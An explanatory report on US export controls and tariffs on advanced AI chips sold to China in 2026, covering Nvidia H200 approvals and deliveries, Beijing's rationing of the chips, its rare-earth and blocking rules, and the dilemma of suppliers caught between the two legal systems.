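In January 2026 Trump used Section 232, a trade law that allows import restrictions on national security grounds, to put a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), the duty covers chips that are not intended for use in the United States. According to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, an H200 travels from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the duty and a laboratory tests the chip, and then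 goes on to China.

Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later export, but Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that the 25% tariff allows no refunds. The tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would be $600 million if customs officials assessed it on the full sale price.

### Approvals and deliveries

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the approvals in November 2026. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips, so Commerce approved about a quarter. The buyers included Tencent (150,000), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). All four were on the Pentagon's list of companies that allegedly support the Chinese military, although Alibaba in October won a court ruling over its listing. Chris McGuire, the former White House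 official, called their share of more than 30 percent "astonishing". Commerce replied that its licensing followed the January rule, which added significant security requirements.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. In raw computing power, 879,000 chips of this class would exceed that total, but very few of the approved chips reached their buyers.

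| Date | Licensed sales to China |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | About 10 companies had US clearance; none had received an H200 |
| July 2026 | Shipments had begun, but BIS's head said they were very few |
| Quarter to July 26 | Nvidia's H200 sales were below $890 million |
| Quarter to October 25 | Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200 |
| November 17 | Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them |

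These sales add up to at most $3.3 billion. Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold. At $30,000 each, roughly the per-chip cost of Megaspeed's H200 orders including the rest of the server, $3.3 billion would buy about 110,000 chips. At $20,000 each, it would buy about 165,000, still less than a fifth of the number approved. AMD's deliveries are not public.

*Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt. Earlier, in August, Nvidia had said that objections from Chinese regulators kept it from selling as many H200s as Washington allowed, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *英伟达披露过去一个季度向中国出售少量H200晶片*, and it had written off $400 million of surplus H200 stock.

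### How Beijing limits American chips

Chinese officials discouraged purchases of American chips before the H200 was on offer. After Washington banned the weaker H20 and then allowed it again in 2025, they told Chinese companies not to buy it. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reported that they also barred the largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, and put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at essentially zero, down from 95 percent a few years earlier.

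Chinese officials chose to ration the H200. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) described one proposal that would have made companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200. In July 2026 The Information reported that officials would let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for running finished models.

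Two unnamed people said in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. Even at $20,000 a chip, the Hong Kong stock would be worth $12 billion, several times what Nvidia has reported selling to China. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of these chips as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high. Three people also said small quantities had traveled through intermediaries and indirect routes.

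### Rare earths and other minerals

China refines most of the world's heavy rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside motors and chipmaking machines. Since April 2025 it has required export licenses for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them.

In October 2025 Beijing went much further with a rule, modeled closely on American practice, that reached foreign companies abroad. According to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025), a company anywhere would have needed China's permission to export a product if Chinese rare earth material made up more than 0.1 percent of it, or if Chinese rare earth technology was used to make it. Under the value test described by Tom's Hardware, a Dutch toolmaker could have needed a Chinese license to send a $100 million machine to Taiwan because it contained $100,000 worth of magnets. The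 usual American threshold for foreign-made goods is 25 percent.

China suspended the October rule a month later, in the truce that also put off the American affiliates rule. The suspension now runs until January 10, 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

In December 2024, China separately banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which chipmakers and arms makers use. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban is suspended until January 27, 2027. China still requires export licenses and forbids sales to US military users.

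Beijing announced the latest extension on November 24, eight days after Washington released its rule on remote access to chips. China's foreign ministry had called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures". The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept minerals flowing. The rule strained that bargain. China did not respond by cutting off minerals, but its two-month extension keeps that option open.

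### China's lists and its rules against foreign sanctions

China's export control list resembles the US Entity List and bars sales of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to listed companies. In June 2026 China added 10 American entities, according to *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports* (Hsiao, 2026). The ban also covers foreigners who transfer such goods of Chinese origin to a listed company, so a Taiwanese firm could break Chinese law with a shipment that never passes through China. In July Beijing listed 14 EU companies in response to European sanctions. It listed 16 American companies in April 2025 and has suspended those listings until January, but the companies' suppliers must still apply for licenses.

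China uses a second list, of "unreliable entities", to punish companies it accuses of harming Chinese interests. It added 67 names in 2025, up from three in 2024, according to Jones Day's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026).

Two Chinese decrees from April 2026 deal with companies that obey foreign restrictions. Decree 834 lets officials investigate foreign companies that interrupt normal business with Chinese partners "in violation of normal market transaction principles". Decree 835 lets the Ministry of Justice declare a foreign measure unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction, after which nobody may carry it out or help others do so. Chinese companies that suffer losses can sue those who comply with the foreign measure.

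The ministry has used Decree 835 against European Commission investigations into Chinese subsidies. In May 2026, China's commerce ministry used older blocking rules to forbid compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese companies. In August it banned all dealings with Compliance Testing, an American company that had helped the US communications regulator act against Chinese businesses, according to Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list* (2026). That ban gives firms that gather evidence for American agencies reason to worry.

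### A supplier caught between two laws

Suppose SMIC's Beijing unit, which is on the Entity List, orders $1 million of American-made pressure transmitters from the Shanghai subsidiary of a Japanese valve maker. The German plant builder Exyte was fined over goods of this kind.

If the subsidiary delivers the transmitters without a license, it breaks US law, even though they are ordinary parts already in China. BIS could fine it up to twice the value of the order, or $2 million, and could restrict the company's access to American goods. The subsidiary could apply for a license, but BIS would normally refuse.

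If the subsidiary turns down the order, SMIC can complain to the Chinese authorities. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) says that Article 15 of Decree 834 could provide a basis for retaliating against foreign companies that refuse sales in order to comply with foreign export controls. Officials could restrict the Japanese parent's trade with China, forbid Chinese companies to deal with it and deny its staff entry. People in China who defy those measures may be unable to leave.

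Decree 835 would make the refusal illegal only if the Ministry of Justice first declared the American rule unlawful. SMIC could then sue for damages. The Shanghai subsidiary could ask the ministry for a waiver because it is a Chinese company, but according to Debevoise, its Japanese parent could not.

The company also has to be careful when asking who will use its goods. Under American rules it is expected to find out, but Decree 834 restricts supply chain investigations that break Chinese law. Debevoise thinks the restriction is unlikely to cover ordinary requests for information about a transaction, and Jones Day thinks it is aimed mainly at data collection for foreign sanctions. An audit on behalf of a US agency would be much riskier than a customer questionnaire.

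The company could replace the American transmitters with Japanese ones. This satisfies both governments if the replacements are not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, so the company would have to check them against both the foreign direct product rule and the 25 percent threshold. It could also stop selling to SMIC, citing commercial reasons. Debevoise advises companies to revise contract clauses that let them withdraw because of foreign sanctions, and to avoid announcing that they are moving away from China.

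For now most suppliers in this position would probably obey Washington. BIS has fined SMIC's suppliers before, while the recent Chinese actions described in The Legal 500's *Update On Counter Sanctions And Their Impact On Multinationals* (2026) involve other industries. The choice is harder for a company with factories in China, such as Samsung or SK Hynix, because Beijing can act directly against its assets and staff there.

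### Lost sales, redirected orders and new locations

Nvidia has lost the most visible sales. China once provided at least a fifth of its data center revenue, but licensed sales there of $2.4 billion made up about 2 percent in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no revenue from AI processors in China. When Washington restricted the H20 chip in April 2025, the company warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion and later took one of $4.5 billion.

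Nvidia's total revenue still doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion a quarter, because other customers bought the chips that China could not. The investment bank Jefferies predicted that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data center revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, while Kress expected no effect on total revenue because of the backlog of demand, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Sales in Southeast Asia can fall steeply without reducing the total as long as buyers elsewhere are waiting.

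Chinese demand has also shifted to weaker chips that need no license. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards from Nvidia, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is more than ten times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales over the two previous quarters, although some of the cards may never be delivered. Chinese chip designers have also had to redirect orders, and TSMC has reportedly steered them to its older 28 and 40 nm processes.

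The effect of US controls on where companies locate factories is hard to measure because tariffs also push production out of China. Server makers need a license to bring advanced chips into a Chinese plant, so they have little choice but to build AI servers elsewhere. Under a January 2026 trade deal, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States in return for better tariff treatment for chips, according to Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026). China can slow such moves with its own export controls. In January 2025, the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES reported that these controls were disrupting efforts by Apple and its manufacturers to relocate production.

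South Korea is exposed mainly through memory chips. SK Hynix supplies Nvidia, so it benefits when Nvidia can sell more chips, but it needs yearly US permission to equip its plants in China.

In Southeast Asia, the risk falls on data centers and their builders. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of Johor's data center capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times, though other published estimates are both higher and lower. On November 17, the day after BIS released its rule, shares in the Malaysian companies MN Holdings and Critical Holdings each fell nearly 20 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Thailand, which had attracted about $22.6 billion of data center investment by February, now faces the same license requirement.

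There is no public figure for the total cost of compliance, but companies can spend money on rules that do not last, as they did with the affiliates rule. In the six weeks before BIS suspended it, companies began compiling ownership records, turning away customers and negotiating rights to audit their distributors, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). They then had to decide whether to keep these measures in case the rule returned.

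### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition only makes them stronger, and that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Nvidia would profit from those sales, but others make a similar argument. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, US officials seem to have concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's push for independence. Fudan's analysts wrote that a complete cutoff could speed up substitution, while limits on volume and performance could keep foreign competitors behind.

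There is good evidence that the controls have increased demand for Chinese chips. Before the controls, Chinese companies bought almost all their AI processors from Nvidia and had little reason to try Huawei's. SMIC's shares rose as much as 9 percent on November 17 as investors bet that the new American rule would lead to more orders for the company.

The 2026 evidence mostly suggests that Chinese factories cannot meet that demand. By the end of October, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Growing demand for AI and tighter enforcement explain part of the increase, but buyers would be unlikely to pay so much for a chip two generations old if they could get enough comparable Chinese ones. Shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell more than 6 percent on the day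 SMIC's shares rose.

China still depends heavily on foreign chips. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centers abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips.

Representative John Moolenaar argued in December 2025 that Huawei's progress had depended on parts that shell companies illegally obtained from Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers. In a letter summarized in Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he predicted that Huawei's next chip would be a step backward once the company had to rely on Chinese factories. The TSMC dies in Huawei's 2024 chips support his claim that Huawei relied on foreign parts, although Huawei denies having used TSMC since 2020. SMIC now makes Huawei's newer processors, but low yields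 and scarce high-bandwidth memory hold Huawei's output to a small fraction of Nvidia's.

The H200 sales partly tested Huang's argument. Washington lifted its ban on a chip that Chinese companies badly wanted, but Beijing kept most of the shipments out to protect its own industry. That suggests American sales can no longer do much to slow China's shift to domestic chips, because Chinese officials will limit those sales. It also gives some support to the claim that the controls started that shift, since Washington had cut off one Nvidia chip after another and given Beijing a reason not to rely on the next one.

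The controls seem to have strengthened China's determination to replace American chips while limiting its ability to do so, mainly by restricting chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory. If SMIC starts making far more working chips, or Chinese memory makers learn to supply Huawei, Huang's argument will look stronger. For now, the 3.4 million chips that companies sought permission to send to China are a sign of how far domestic supply falls short.
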